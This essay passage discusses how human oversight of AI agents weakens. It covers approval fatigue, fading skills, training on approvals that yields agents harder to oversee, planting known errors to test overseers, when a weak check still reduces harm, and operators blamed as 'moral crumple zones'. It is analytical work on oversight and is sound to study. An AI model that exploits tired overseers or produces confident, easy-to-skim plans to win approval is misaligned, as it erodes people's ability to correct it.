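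They describe several ways human oversight of an agent can weaken. The agent produces plans, tool requests and results faster than a person can review them. In what they call approval fatigue, the user stops reading closely after many approvals. Over months, people who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. Poor oversight could also affect the agent's training. If developers train on approvals as a sign of good work, a tired overseer will reward plans that are confident and easy to skim, and later versions would become harder to oversee.

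This position paper reports no new experiment. Its most direct evidence is a study of experienced developers who supervised coding agents. They tended to assume that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests, and they lost track of the code they had to review. The paper also cites user complaints, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. Most of the other evidence comes from older research on automation and from studies of chatbots, such as one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The paper describes no study that followed the same overseers of agents over months to see whether they missed more errors, so the training loop is a plausible prediction.

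The slogan also combines two claims. There is good evidence that skills fade when people stop using them, but much less that supervising is harmful in itself. A developer who supervises an agent in the morning and writes code in the afternoon might lose very little skill.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the job:

- **Before a decision:** users record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
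- **During the work:** the agent has clear limits on what it may do alone, groups related actions for review and stops before consequential ones.
- **In the organisation:** overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks, regularly work without the agent and don't benefit personally from approving its output.

They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. This comes closest to testing whether a person can intervene. If an overseer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the company knows the overseer misses many errors, although the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. Planting errors also makes them more common, which gives people a reason to keep looking. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, and someone has to remove any that the overseer misses before they do harm.

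Most of these measures slow the work down, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people seem to prefer systems that do less to prevent over-reliance. They also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure of attention may stop being useful once people are judged by it.

Some argue that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions. This difference makes the task harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. The argument that better explanations won't solve the problem is stronger, because an explanation can't help an overseer who is too tired to read it.

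### Is a weak check better than none?

Someone could accept all this and still want a person in the loop. An overseer who catches only 30 percent of an agent's harmful actions still prevents 30 percent of the harm. No safety plan included the pilot in the spare seat, but he probably saved a full aircraft.

This argument assumes that the check changes nothing else. Suppose that a company gives its agent more freedom because a person is watching, and the number of harmful actions doubles from 10 to 20 a year. If the overseer catches 30 percent, 14 get through, which is more than before. In general, if the check leads the company to accept k times as many harmful actions, it reduces harm only if the overseer catches a share greater than

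1 − 1/k

When the number doubles, the overseer has to catch more than half.

Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green's argument that this happens in government, where oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the results. They also cite a review of over 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. It found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses mainly in decision tasks. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person tended to make the result worse.

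That is a reason not to have people second-guess every routine decision. It is a weaker reason not to have them watch for rare disasters, because an overseer who slightly lowers the average quality of decisions could still be worth having if they stop one regional blackout. A weak check is therefore worth keeping if it is inexpensive and the company designs everything else as if the check were not there.

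### Who takes the blame?

A nominal overseer may also end up protecting the company more than the public. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator nearest to a failure in a complex automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France 447.

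After the 737 MAX crashes, some critics questioned the pilots' abilities, although both captains had flown Boeing 737s for more than 5,000 hours. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber after the Tempe crash, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Operators can still be at fault, even if Elish is right. The Tempe operator could have watched the road, and it was her job to do so. The feasibility test helps to identify such cases. If a typical trained person in the same position would have had the time, information, skill and authority to prevent the harm, it is reasonable to ask why the operator didn't. Otherwise, most of the responsibility lies with whoever relied on the operator.

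A human role that exists only on paper can also weaken the rights of people affected by a decision. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in European data law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". A company that adds a person who approves everything may therefore have to explain its decisions to fewer people.

Fear of blame can also make operators less effective. The grid operator at 5:40 may have to cut off thousands of customers to prevent a blackout that nobody will see. An operator who expects to be punished if the cut proves unnecessary will probably spend several of the ten minutes looking for another way. The company can save those minutes by stating in writing, before any emergency, when operators may disconnect customers and that it will support them if they do.
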